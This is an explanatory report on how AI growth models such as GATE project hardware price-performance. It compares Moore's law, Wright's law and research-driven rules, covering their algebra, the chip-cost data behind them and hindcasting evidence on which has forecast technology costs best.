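# Production, research spending or time: what drives hardware price-performance in AI growth models

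## What is hardware price-performance, and why does an AI growth model need a rule for it?

Hardware price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar of computer hardware buys. The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it performs per second (FLOP/s), and its price-performance is that speed divided by its price, in FLOP/s per dollar. The inverse is the unit cost of computation, which halves when price-performance doubles.

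A chip's price alone is a poor guide to how much computation a dollar buys. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, launched its P100 at $5,700 in 2016 and its H100 at $34,000 in 2022. Yet the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the inputs to AI. Similar gains have occurred throughout the history of computing, and economists disagree about their cause. Some credit the experience manufacturers gain from production, some credit research spending, and some forecasters simply extrapolate the trend over time. This disagreement matters for models of AI and economic growth because they have to project the gains forward.

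### From dollars to AI capability

A growth model is a set of equations for how an economy's output, investment and technology change over time. An AI growth model adds a link from computing to automation. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), investors spend money on chips, and price-performance determines how much computing capacity that money buys. Effective compute is this capacity adjusted for better algorithms, which achieve more with each operation. Developers use some of the effective compute to train AI systems and the rest to run them. Larger training runs let AI do a wider range of tasks, while more capacity for running the systems supplies more "digital workers" for each task. Both raise output, and part of that output is reinvested in chips.

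GATE's benchmark for converting money to capacity is an H100, which costs about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. Over a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the chip can perform roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 10^18 FLOP per year for each dollar. That figure applies only to new purchases. Cheaper chips don't add capacity to those already in use, whereas a better algorithm improves what all of them can do.

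So far, spending has contributed more to the growth of training computation than price-performance has. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used in frontier training runs grows 5× a year and their cost grows 3.5× a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives growth of about 1.4× a year in computation per dollar. But spending cannot grow that fast for long. At 3.5× a year, the cost of a training run would rise from a billion dollars to more than the annual output of the United States within nine years. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines, described in *Transformative AI and Compute*, capped spending on a single run at 1% of the largest country's GDP. Once spending reaches such a cap, it can grow only as fast as the economy, and most further growth in raw computation has to come from price-performance. A model that runs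 for decades therefore depends heavily on price-performance, which matters less in a forecast for next year.

### Computing the figure

For example, SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100's top speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s when each number takes up 16 bits of memory, and 1,979 trillion when each takes up 8. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. Its price-performance was therefore about 38 billion FLOP/s per dollar with 16-bit numbers, or 76 billion with 8-bit numbers.

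To keep the choice of format from deciding the answer, Epoch multiplies speed by the number of bits. For the H100, 989 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 both come to about 15,800 trillion "bit-operations" per second, and dividing by $26,000 gives 6.1 × 10^11 per dollar. For the whole market in a given quarter, the calculation adds up the performance of every chip sold and divides by everything that buyers spent:

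P = (sum over chips of performance × units sold) ÷ (sum over chips of price × units sold)

Each type of chip thus counts in proportion to the money spent on it. These are the figures for the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Spending, billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 32.0 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 15.5 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.6 |
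| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| All others | 2.42 | 9.0 |

The weighted average is about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, or 2.3 times the H100's figure. In the first quarter of 2023 it was 5.6 × 10^11. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters gives growth of 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Price-performance doubles every 1.7 years at 49% growth, and every 1.4 to 2.3 years across the confidence interval.

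This is the best current estimate of the trend, but it is imprecise because it rests on only three years of data. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, because growth was uneven and most of it came late, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Small differences in the rate also compound. Over ten years, price-performance grows 22-fold at 36% a year, 54-fold at 49%, and about 160-fold at 66%.

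Longer records show slower growth. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips gives a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years since the early 2010s, equivalent to 32% a year. An older Epoch AI study of graphics chips, the family from which most AI chips descend, found doubling times of 2.95 years for the top models and 2.3 years for a sample measured at 16-bit speed. These older series compare individual chips, while the newer one tracks the average dollar spent, so its higher figure does not necessarily mean that growth has accelerated. The average can change even when no chip does. If the buyers of GB300s in late 2025 had been able to buy Google's TPU v6e on Google's terms, they would have received two and a half times as much performance per dollar on this measure.

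### What the figure leaves out

Google's and Nvidia's chip prices are not directly comparable. Google has its chips made for its own use, so Epoch prices them near the cost of procurement, whereas Nvidia's prices include its profit. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares that production cost with reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000, which implies a gross margin on the chip of around 80%. Memory accounts for $2,900 of the production cost, and the two pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic together account for $900. The estimate excludes research and development, which the margin has to pay for, so not all of the margin is profit.

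This gap makes theories of technical progress harder to test, because the theories mostly concern the cost of making computation, while the data mostly record what buyers pay. Suppose a B200 costs $6,400 to make and sells for $32,000. If competition cut the margin from 80% to 50%, the price would fall to $12,800 and price-performance would rise 2.5 times. That would equal the entire measured gain between early 2023 and late 2025, without any technical improvement. Conversely, a rising margin would hide real progress.

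The speeds are also theoretical maxima from specification sheets. Real programs leave part of a chip idle while it waits for data or for other chips, and Cotra's model assumed that training runs achieve about a third of the maximum. A constant shortfall would lower price-performance without changing its growth rate, but the shortfall varies. The Decoder reported from a recent round of MLPerf, an industry speed test, that software improvements alone had doubled Nvidia's throughput on the same hardware. A modeller has to decide whether to count such a gain as hardware or software progress, and avoid counting it twice.

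Number formats raise a similar accounting problem. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, but AI developers have already moved from 32-bit numbers to 8 or even 4 bits, so there is little or no room to repeat that gain. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it put the growth in raw operations per second at around 20% a year and credited further improvement to shorter formats and to circuits specialised for AI arithmetic. Anyone who extends the plain FLOP/s trend of the 2010s therefore assumes that a nearly exhausted source of gains will continue. Counting bit-operations avoids this, but it leaves out the speedup that users got from shorter formats.

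However, FLOP/s per dollar may well understate recent progress in hardware for running AI systems, as opposed to training them, because it leaves out memory. An H100 can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so it must perform about 295 operations on each byte to reach its full 16-bit speed. A model producing text one word at a time often needs far fewer, and memory bandwidth then limits its speed. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) therefore describes hardware by four quantities: computing speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delay in synchronising chips. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) built a similar index for Epoch, adding memory and communication between chips to FLOP/s. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while capacity measured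 in 8-bit operations grew 2.6×.

Leaving electricity out of price-performance does little to distort its growth rate. A chip drawing 1,000 watts continuously uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $700, under 3% of the price of an H100. Epoch AI also finds that the power drawn per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat. Grid capacity is a separate constraint, which limits the number of chips rather than their price. Networking, cooling and buildings are bigger omissions. An earlier Epoch AI series included some of these costs by assigning each chip an eighth of the cost of an eight-chip server, but the newer series counts only the chip module.

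Many users rent chips instead of buying them, and rents give a different measure of price-performance. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared that transaction price with a median advertised rate of $3.53 in the same month. At $2.74 an hour, a dollar buys at most 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP. If an H100 is bought for $26,000, each dollar yields about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP a year, or nearly 5 × 10^18 over an assumed life of four years. The difference pays for electricity, buildings, staff, idle hours, finance and the owner's profit. Rents also depend on how scarce chips are, so they can rise on an old chip whose specifications never change. They rose by 40% in the shortage that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described in 2026. Purchase prices, with an allowance for the data centre around the chip, better suit a growth model that tracks investment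 in computing capital. Rents suit a narrower question, such as what one more training run would cost this month.

### Three rules for the future

Whichever measure a modeller picks, the past trend has to become a rule for the future, and three rules are in common use.

Under the generalised Moore's law, the unit cost of computation falls by the same percentage every year, regardless of production or spending. (Moore's original observation was that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Under Wright's law, also called the experience curve, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (everything made to date) doubles. Under the research-driven rule, the growth rate of price-performance depends on research spending and on the current level of price-performance.

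Economists call a variable exogenous if the modeller sets its path, and endogenous if the model calculates the path from its other variables. Moore's law makes price-performance exogenous, because the modeller enters a growth rate, say 49% a year, that no event in the simulated economy can alter. The other two rules can make it endogenous, but only if the model also determines production or research spending. If the modeller fixes future research budgets, events in the model cannot affect price-performance under the research-driven rule either.

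Suppose AI companies buy twice as many chips as anyone expected. Under Moore's law, twice the spending buys twice the computation, and price-performance keeps improving at the same rate. Under Wright's law, the extra chips bring the next doubling of cumulative production forward, so later buyers pay less than they would have. Under the research-driven rule, the purchases have no direct effect, but chip companies may put some of the revenue into research, and AI systems may come to do part of that research, which would speed up progress.

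The last two cases contain a feedback loop in which AI raises the demand for chips or the supply of research, computation gets cheaper, and cheaper computation yields more capable AI. The strength of this loop is hard to estimate, and diminishing returns may keep it weak, but a modeller who chooses Moore's law assumes it doesn't exist. The choice of rule also affects estimates of what policies would do. A limit on chip production would slow the fall in unit costs under Wright's law, and a research subsidy would speed it up under the research-driven rule. Under Moore's law, neither policy would change how much computation a dollar of hardware buys.

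## What do the three rules say, and when do they agree?

Each of the three rules is an equation for unit cost or for price-performance (P). Moore's law began in the chip industry, Wright's law in aircraft manufacturing, and the research-driven rule in the economics of growth. The causes behind them differ, but when production and research both grow steadily, all three fit the same history and give the same forecast. With a few more assumptions, Wright's law becomes a version of the research-driven rule.

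### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of how the cost of an airplane fell as a manufacturer built more of them. According to Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright plotted cost against each airplane's place in the production sequence, and the points lay along a straight line on logarithmic scales. The data were sparse, with fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in the other. A straight line on such scales corresponds to a power law:

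c = B × X^(−w)

Here c is the unit cost, X is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit and w is the experience exponent. Price-performance, P, is 1/c, so it rises in proportion to X^w. If X grows at a rate g, P grows at w × g.

Most people quote a learning rate instead of w. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−w)

Mishina fitted the curve to Boeing's wartime output of B-17 bombers and found w = 0.472 for the direct labour in each airframe. Since 2^(−0.472) is 0.721, labour hours fell by 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output. Conversely, w = −log2(1 − learning rate), so a learning rate of 20% means w = 0.32 and one of 50% means w = 1. Cost estimators often quote the curve's "slope", the fraction of the cost that remains after a doubling, so a 90% slope is a learning rate of 10%.

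The slope sometimes refers to the average cost of all units so far. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, from the US Government Accountability Office's guidance on estimating costs, associates Wright with this version, in which the average falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of output. If the first ten units average $100 and the slope is 90%, the first twenty average $90. The twenty cost $1,800 in total and the first ten cost $1,000, so the next ten average $80 each. After many units, the two versions share an exponent and the latest unit costs 1 − w times the average, so the choice of version changes the estimate of today's cost but not the rate of progress.

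Wright attributed his result to more proficient workers, fewer interruptions from design changes, machine setup time spread over more units, and better tooling that lets less skilled people do the work. As Mishina points out, Adam Smith gave almost the same reasons for the productivity of a pin factory, and he was explaining the benefits of large-scale production, not of accumulated practice. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright took care not to call the result a learning curve.

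The usual causal explanation, "learning by doing", came later. In one version, workers on the line get better with practice, and in another, engineers improve the process using feedback from the shop floor. Cumulative production then serves as a proxy for all the effort that has gone into a technology. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) cites a different argument, that past production mainly raises a firm's expectations of future sales. Higher expected sales make research more worthwhile, and the research lowers costs. If that is right, Wright's law describes chips well only because research budgets follow production.

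Measuring X takes some guesswork, because records rarely go back to the first unit. Lafond and colleagues assume that production had always grown at the average rate seen in their data, so they estimate total earlier production as the first recorded year's output divided by the growth rate. That is two years' worth of output at 50% growth and twenty at 5%. For slow-growing products, the result can depend mostly on this assumption. Their exponent for milk is 2.59, a learning rate of 83%, but cumulative milk production grew by only 0.7% a year, so a doubling would take about a century. The problem is minor for computer memory, because cumulative production grew 88% a year. At any date, roughly half of all the memory made so far was less than a year old.

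### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, then head of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) that the cost per component, such as a transistor, depends on how many components a chip holds. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but beyond some point so many of the more complex chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and Moore expected that number to rise to about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

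Moore also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. A chip with twenty times as many components, each at a tenth of the cost, would cost twice as much. The number of components per chip and the cost per component are therefore different measures, and when chips become more expensive, the number grows faster than the cost per component falls.

According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore based his forecast on a line through five data points for chips developed between 1959 and 1964. The line implied that the number of components would double every year. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years.

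Forecasters have since generalised the idea to the cost of any technology:

c = B × e^(−m × t)

Here t is time in years and B is the initial cost. The cost falls at the continuous rate m, or by the fraction 1 − e^(−m) each year, and P grows at the same continuous rate. Moore's forecast of a tenfold fall in five years gives m = ln(10)/5 = 0.46, or a 37% fall each year. Epoch AI's recent estimate that the price-performance of AI chips grows 49% a year gives m = 0.40, or a fall of about a third each year.

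The general rule gives almost no causal explanation. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) describes it as the view that progress is inexorable and does not depend on anything people can control, such as research. That goes well beyond what Moore wrote. His 1965 article included both production and research in its argument. It made the cost forecast conditional on manufacturers producing the larger circuits in at least moderate quantities, and it said that engineering effort could raise the share of working chips as far as was economically justified.

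Time doesn't make chips cheaper by itself, so it must be a proxy for something else that advances steadily. That could be general scientific progress or the experience engineers gain by solving problems. Mishina notes that some economists measure experience by elapsed time, on the grounds that engineers keep solving problems whether or not the factory is busy.

A third candidate is the industry's own schedule. The Computer History Museum calls Moore's forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies made it a target and expected their engineers to meet it. If chip companies raise their research budgets by whatever it takes to stay on schedule, Moore's law would describe the past accurately but fail as soon as they could no longer afford the increases. A forecast based only on time would not predict that failure.

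### The research-driven rule

The research-driven rule arose from a problem in growth theory. In the models that Paul Romer and others developed around 1990, the growth rate of productivity was proportional to the amount of research. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, explains that if a constant share of a growing population works in research, the number of researchers grows exponentially, so the growth rate of income should too. This did not happen in the twentieth century. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, had proposed a modified model that fits the evidence, in which the amount of existing knowledge can make further growth harder.

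*GATE* applies this equation to hardware price-performance:

growth rate of P = θ × P^(−φ) × I^λ

I is yearly spending on hardware research, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research and absorbs the units.

Lambda (λ) measures how strongly progress responds to spending. Doubling I multiplies the growth rate of P by 2^λ, so progress becomes twice as fast with λ = 1 and 41% faster with λ = 0.5. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains that λ might be below 1 because if twice as many teams work on a problem at once, some of them duplicate each other's discoveries.

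Phi (φ) is the rate at which progress gets harder. Doubling price-performance (P) multiplies its growth rate by 2^(−φ) if research spending stays the same. With φ = 0.2, each doubling slows further progress by 13%. With φ = 0 there is no slowdown, as in Romer's model. A negative φ would mean that earlier advances make percentage gains easier, and growth would accelerate even on a fixed budget.

Jones has also used φ for 1 minus the quantity called φ here and in *GATE*, so a value of 0.2 here is 0.8 in that notation. Both values describe the same technology, in which better chips make it easier to achieve a gain of a fixed absolute size but harder to achieve a gain of a fixed percentage.

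To find the rate of steady growth, call the growth rate of P "G" and take logarithms of both sides:

ln G = ln θ − φ × ln P + λ × ln I

Now take the rate of change of each term. The rate of change of ln P is G itself, and that of ln I is the growth rate of research spending, g_I. So:

growth rate of G = −φ × G + λ × g_I

Growth is steady when G stops changing, which requires the right-hand side to be zero:

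G = (λ/φ) × g_I

If φ is positive, this steady state is stable. When G is above it, the right-hand side is negative and growth slows; when G is below it, growth speeds up.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that the number of transistors on a chip grew about 35% a year for nearly half a century, while the number of researchers needed to sustain that growth rose more than 18-fold. The paper measures research effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, and because progress was steady, research effort must have grown at about that rate. Dividing 0.068 by 0.35 gives φ/λ = 0.19, close to the 0.2 that Jones reports for Moore's law. The inverse, λ/φ, is about 5, so chip density grew about 5% for every 1% of growth in research effort.

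A permanent increase in research raises the level of P but not its steady growth rate, which depends only on how fast research grows. With these numbers, permanently doubling research would eventually make P 2^5, or 32, times as high as it would otherwise have been, but this would take decades. If λ is 1, the growth rate doubles at once and then declines, and after ten years it is still a third above its old value. A model that runs for only ten or twenty years will therefore be away from the steady state for most of the run.

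If research stops growing but continues at a constant level, P keeps rising at an ever slower percentage rate. The reason is easier to see from another form of the same equation. With λ = 1, solving it for P gives

P = constant × R^(1/φ)

where R is cumulative research, that is, all the research done so far, including whatever produced the starting level of P. This has the same shape as Wright's law, with research in place of production. Each doubling of R yields 1/φ doublings of P, and this number is the returns to hardware research, r. At φ = 0.2, r is 5. On a constant budget each doubling of R takes twice as long as the one before, so each five doublings of price-performance do too. For other values of λ, r equals λ/φ under steady growth.

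### Why the rules so often agree

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Wright's law follows automatically when costs and cumulative production both follow steady exponentials. Suppose the cost falls at a rate m, as under Moore's law, and cumulative production grows at a rate g:

c = B × e^(−m × t)

X = A × e^(g × t)

The second equation gives t = ln(X/A)/g. Putting this into the first gives

c = B × (X/A)^(−m/g)

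which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Economists call this Sahal's identity.

Nagy and colleagues checked the identity on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They estimated w, m and g separately for each one and found that w was nearly always close to m/g. Lafond and colleagues repeated the test on 51 technologies with a different method, in which w comes from comparing each year's change in cost with the same year's change in cumulative production. Here are six of their technologies, with dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main working memory of computers, among them:

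| Technology | m | g | m ÷ g | Fitted w | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| DRAM | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Hard disk drives | 0.593 | 0.608 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 47% |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 17% |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |

The identity holds well for transistors, DRAM and solar panels. It holds less well for laser diodes and wind turbines, whose production grew unevenly. The growth rate of cumulative laser diode production averaged 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.63, compared with an average of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.12 for transistors. The fit gives the most weight to years in which experience jumps, so if costs don't fall correspondingly fast in those years, the fitted w is below m/g.

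The derivation doesn't depend on what made the cost fall. If costs had fallen purely with time, and sales had grown steadily because the world was getting richer, a plot of cost against cumulative production would still be a straight line on logarithmic scales. A forecaster could calculate a learning rate from that line even though production hadn't caused the fall in cost.

The identity also means that a learning rate depends on how fast production grew as well as on how fast costs fell. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the costs of two industrial chemicals, methanol and vinyl acetate, both fell 8% a year. Methanol has a learning rate of 47% and vinyl acetate one of 35% because methanol production grew more slowly, so the difference doesn't show that methanol producers were better at learning.

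The same reasoning extends to research. If research spending grows at a steady rate g_I, and P has had time to reach its steady state, then

m = w × g = (λ/φ) × g_I

and all three rules fit the same history and give the same forecast for as long as the growth rates persist. This largely explains why contests between Moore's law and Wright's law on historical data end so close to a draw.

### What counts as a unit of experience

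Applying Wright's law to chips requires deciding whether X counts transistors or chips, a kind of decision that aircraft makers rarely face. Suppose a factory makes a million chips a year, then shrinks its transistors so that each chip holds twice as many and sells for the same price. Yearly output has doubled if X counts transistors, but hasn't changed if X counts chips.

Experience can reasonably be measured in wafers, chips or transistors. Workers and machines handle wafers (the discs of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips), and a wafer needs roughly the same handling however many transistors it holds. If experience comes from running the factory, wafers or chips are the natural unit. But the cost in question is the cost of a transistor, and Wright's law normally uses the same unit for cost and quantity, which is a reason to count transistors. Counting transistors means, however,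 that part of the growth in "experience" is the improvement that experience is supposed to explain. The unit also changes over time. Nagy and colleagues note that a transistor on a modern chip may perform quite differently from an early one sold on its own.

AI growth models face the same choice, since X could count AI chips or the FLOP/s those chips provide. If it counts FLOP/s, the quantity bought each year equals spending multiplied by price-performance. When spending rises by 10% and price-performance by 50%, buyers get 65% more computation. In continuous growth rates, under steady growth:

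g = growth of spending + growth of P

Under Wright's law, P grows at w × g. Putting the two together gives

growth of P = w × (growth of spending + growth of P)

and solving for the growth of P gives

growth of P = [w/(1 − w)] × growth of spending

The ratios in this paragraph are simple arithmetic on Lafond and colleagues' exponents, not their findings. For transistors, w = 0.849 and w/(1 − w) is 5.6, so each 1% of growth in spending on transistors goes with 5.6% growth in transistors per dollar. For DRAM, w = 0.680 and the ratio is 2.1.

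The ratio is so much larger than w because of feedback. If spending on transistors grows 10% a year, the extra purchases alone raise price-performance by 8.5% a year. But each dollar then buys more transistors, so X grows by a further 8.5%, which raises price-performance by another 7.2%, and so on. These gains add up to 56% a year.

If X counts chips and the price of a chip stays constant, the number of chips grows only as fast as spending. The exponent that fits the same history is then 5.6 instead of 0.85, and the learning rate is 98% instead of 44%. Each exponent is valid only with its own unit. Applying the transistor exponent of 0.85 to the number of chips would predict that 10% growth in chips raises price-performance by 8.5%, instead of the 56% that fits the data.

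### From Wright's law to a research rule

Chip companies pay for much of their research out of sales. If they spend a fixed share of sales on research, research spending grows exactly as fast as spending on chips, so P also grows by w/(1 − w) percentage points for each percentage point of growth in research spending. Wright's law then gives the same growth in P as a research-driven rule with r = w/(1 − w).

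The match does not even require steady growth. Write S for yearly spending. The growth rate of X is this year's production divided by everything made so far, or S × P/X. Under Wright's law the growth rate of P is w times that. Since P is proportional to X^w, X is proportional to P^(1/w), and substituting this for X gives

growth rate of P = constant × S × P^(1 − 1/w)

If research is a fixed share of S, this is the research-driven equation with λ = 1 and φ = (1 − w)/w, which gives φ = 0.18 for transistors and 0.47 for DRAM.

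The transistor figure is very close to the 0.19 implied by the study of Bloom and colleagues, which used numbers of researchers and no data on production. The transistor figure's r of 5.6 is also close to the 5.2 that Tom Davidson used for hardware in a 2023 model of AI takeoff. The agreement between the two studies mostly reflects similar growth in spending and research, so it is not independent confirmation of either method. The figures of Lafond and colleagues imply that spending on transistors grew about 8% a year (0.582 minus 0.498), while research effort grew about 7%. Dividing similar rates of progress by similar rates of input growth gives similar ratios, whichever input caused the progress. The two studies also measure slightly different things, since one tracks the cost of a transistor and the other the number of transistors on a chip.

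The conversion is also very sensitive to w when w is close to 1. Raising w from 0.80 to 0.90 changes the learning rate only from 43% to 46%, but it raises r from 4 to 9. Using m/g in place of the fitted w moves r only from 5.6 to 5.9 for transistors, but from 10 to about 40 for hard disk drives. The hard disk figure changes so much because spending on hard disks barely grew, so the calculation divides a large rate of progress by a growth rate close to zero. The DRAM figure, with w further from 1, moves only from 2.1 to 2.4.

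At w = 1, the conversion gives φ = 0, which is Romer's case, and a constant budget sustains exponential growth. Above 1, φ is negative and constant spending would make P grow faster and faster, without limit. Some products in the data, including milk, have exponents above 1, but their costs fell faster than their production grew, so total spending on them shrank and this runaway growth did not occur. An exponent of 1 or more would be a poor assumption for a growth model in which AI raises spending on chips, because growth would accelerate without limit for reasons that have little to do with AI.

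### When the rules part

Moore's law and Wright's law stop agreeing as soon as the growth rate of cumulative production changes. The research-driven rule departs from Moore's law when the growth rate of research changes, although it takes time to respond fully. Converting w to r depends on several further conditions, some of which are doubtful for AI chips.

For Wright's law and the research-driven rule to agree, research must keep pace with sales. If chip sales grow 10% a year but companies raise research by only 5% a year, then with the transistor figures, P eventually grows 56% a year under Wright's law and 28% under the research-driven rule. Research could easily fall behind in a boom, when sales jump and companies cannot hire experienced engineers fast enough.

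Research must also have λ = 1. Suppose instead that λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.09. The ratio λ/φ is still 5.6, so steady growth is unchanged, but the response to a sudden change is different. Doubling both sales and research immediately doubles the growth rate of P under Wright's law, but raises it by only 41% under the research-driven rule. *GATE* suggests lowering λ if a modeller thinks a shortage of human researchers limits what money can buy, but Wright's law has no corresponding parameter.

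The conversion holds only if a chip's price moves in line with its cost. If Nvidia's margins rise, the same spending buys fewer chips, and cumulative production grows more slowly than the conversion assumes. Lafond and colleagues mostly had to use prices in place of costs, and they warn that this biases the estimates whenever the two change at different rates.

The conversion works only if the modeller measures production and research over the same range of products. Phone processors and AI chips use many of the same manufacturing techniques. If experience with phone chips lowers the cost of AI chips, then X should include both, and a surge in AI chips alone will raise X by a much smaller percentage than it raises AI chip sales. Research spending is also hard to assign to one kind of chip, because a new manufacturing process benefits many kinds at once.

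Finally, the rules agree only if price-performance, P, is far from any physical ceiling, or if the modeller applies the same ceiling to every rule. *GATE* multiplies the growth rate of P by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as P approaches a maximum. If the maximum is a million times the starting level, the factor reaches one half when P has risen a thousandfold, and the same research then yields half the growth it would without the ceiling. Neither Moore's law nor Wright's law has such a limit in its usual form, so a modeller who compares either with *GATE*'s rule without adding one will find a difference caused by the ceiling rather than by the choice of production, research or time as the driver.

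## Which rule has forecast technology costs best?

Wright's law has the best forecasting record, but it beat Moore's law only slightly, in tests that used information no real forecaster would have. The research-driven rule has no comparable record because the main tests did not include research spending.

The evidence comes from hindcasting, in which a researcher fits a rule to the data up to a past date and compares its forecasts with what happened later. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the complete record, because a rule with enough adjustable parameters can fit the past closely and still forecast badly.

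### Six rules and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues ran the broadest contest. Their 62 technologies included chemicals, computer hardware and energy, and each had an unbroken yearly series of cost and production lasting 10 to 39 years. They compared six rules:

| Rule | What unit cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
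| Goddard | The current year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | The current year's production and earlier cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

For each technology and each possible starting year, the study fitted every rule to the earlier data and forecast the cost in every later year. It measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted cost, so predicting double the true cost is as large an error as predicting half. Excluding Nordhaus's rule left 37,745 errors to compare, 7,549 for each of the other five rules.

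Errors grew similarly with the forecasting horizon for all five rules. The square root of the error, with the error measured in base-10 logarithms, started between 0.16 and 0.19 and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. In the middle of those ranges, a typical forecast is wrong by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of 3 after twenty. Across the full ranges, the ten-year error is a factor of about 1.4 to 1.7.

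Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but its advantage over Moore's law appeared mainly at long horizons and was only borderline significant at the 5% level. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so how far to trust a forecast depends much more on the technology than on the rule. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast under any of the rules.

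### Why scale and combined rules did worse

Goddard's rule attributes falling costs to economies of scale. A factory that makes more units in a year can spread its fixed costs over more of them, so the rule predicts costs from annual production alone. At short horizons, its forecasts were significantly worse than those of all the other rules. Nagy and colleagues conclude that cumulative production contains information that annual production lacks, which suggests that learning occurs as well as economies of scale.

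Annual production is more volatile than cumulative production, which may also explain part of the result. In the data that Lafond and colleagues later used, the yearly growth of magnesium production had a standard deviation of 63 percentage points, compared with 21 for cumulative production. Under Goddard's rule, a drop in annual production implies an immediate rise in cost, and a recovery implies an immediate fall. If costs do not follow these swings, one-year forecasts are less accurate. Over ten or twenty years the swings matter less than the trend, and the rule did about as well as the others.

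Goddard's rule was never much less accurate, so the comparison did not show that scale is unimportant. A better test would need industries whose annual production fell for a long time while cumulative production kept rising. Costs should then rise under Goddard's rule and keep falling under Wright's. The database had very few such cases.

Nordhaus's rule failed for a different reason, overfitting. The economist William Nordhaus, who argued that simple experience curves overstate learning, put time and cumulative production into one equation. The rule fitted past data well but made large and inconsistent errors on later data, so Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison.

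Suppose costs have fallen 10% a year while cumulative production has grown 20% a year, both as continuous rates. All of these versions of the combined rule fit that history perfectly:

| Yearly change due to time | Experience exponent | Past change in cost | Forecast if production growth slows to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 0 | −10% | −10% |
| 0% | 0.5 | −10% | −7.5% |
| +30% | 2 | −10% | 0% |

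In the last version, time raises costs by 30% a year while experience lowers them by 40%, which is absurd. But steady data cannot rule it out, and a little noise in a short series can make it the best fit. Its forecast then goes badly wrong as soon as production growth changes. Moore's and Wright's laws avoid this problem because each has only one driver. The rule of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen also has two drivers, and its errors grew significantly faster with the forecast horizon than those of Wright's law.

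### An earlier result in favour of experience

In *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (2006), Stephan Alberth judged Wright's law much more favourably. Alberth tested it on 12 technologies, including DRAM, solar modules, laser diodes, gas turbines and the Ford Model T, and measured forecast horizons in doublings of cumulative production instead of years. One doubling typically took two to six years, and the data allowed up to 130 forecasts one doubling ahead.

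The average error in logarithms was close to zero at one doubling and about 5% at six, though only four technologies had enough data for the six-doubling test. That error is small compared with the drop in costs of almost three quarters that a 20% learning rate would produce over six doublings.

Measured in dollars, however, the forecasts were too low on average. Suppose a rule predicts a cost of $100, and the true cost is equally likely to be $50 or $200. The logarithmic errors cancel, but the average cost is $125, 25% above the forecast. Average computation per dollar is also 25% above its forecast. A modeller who averages over uncertain futures therefore gets different results depending on whether they average costs or price-performance.

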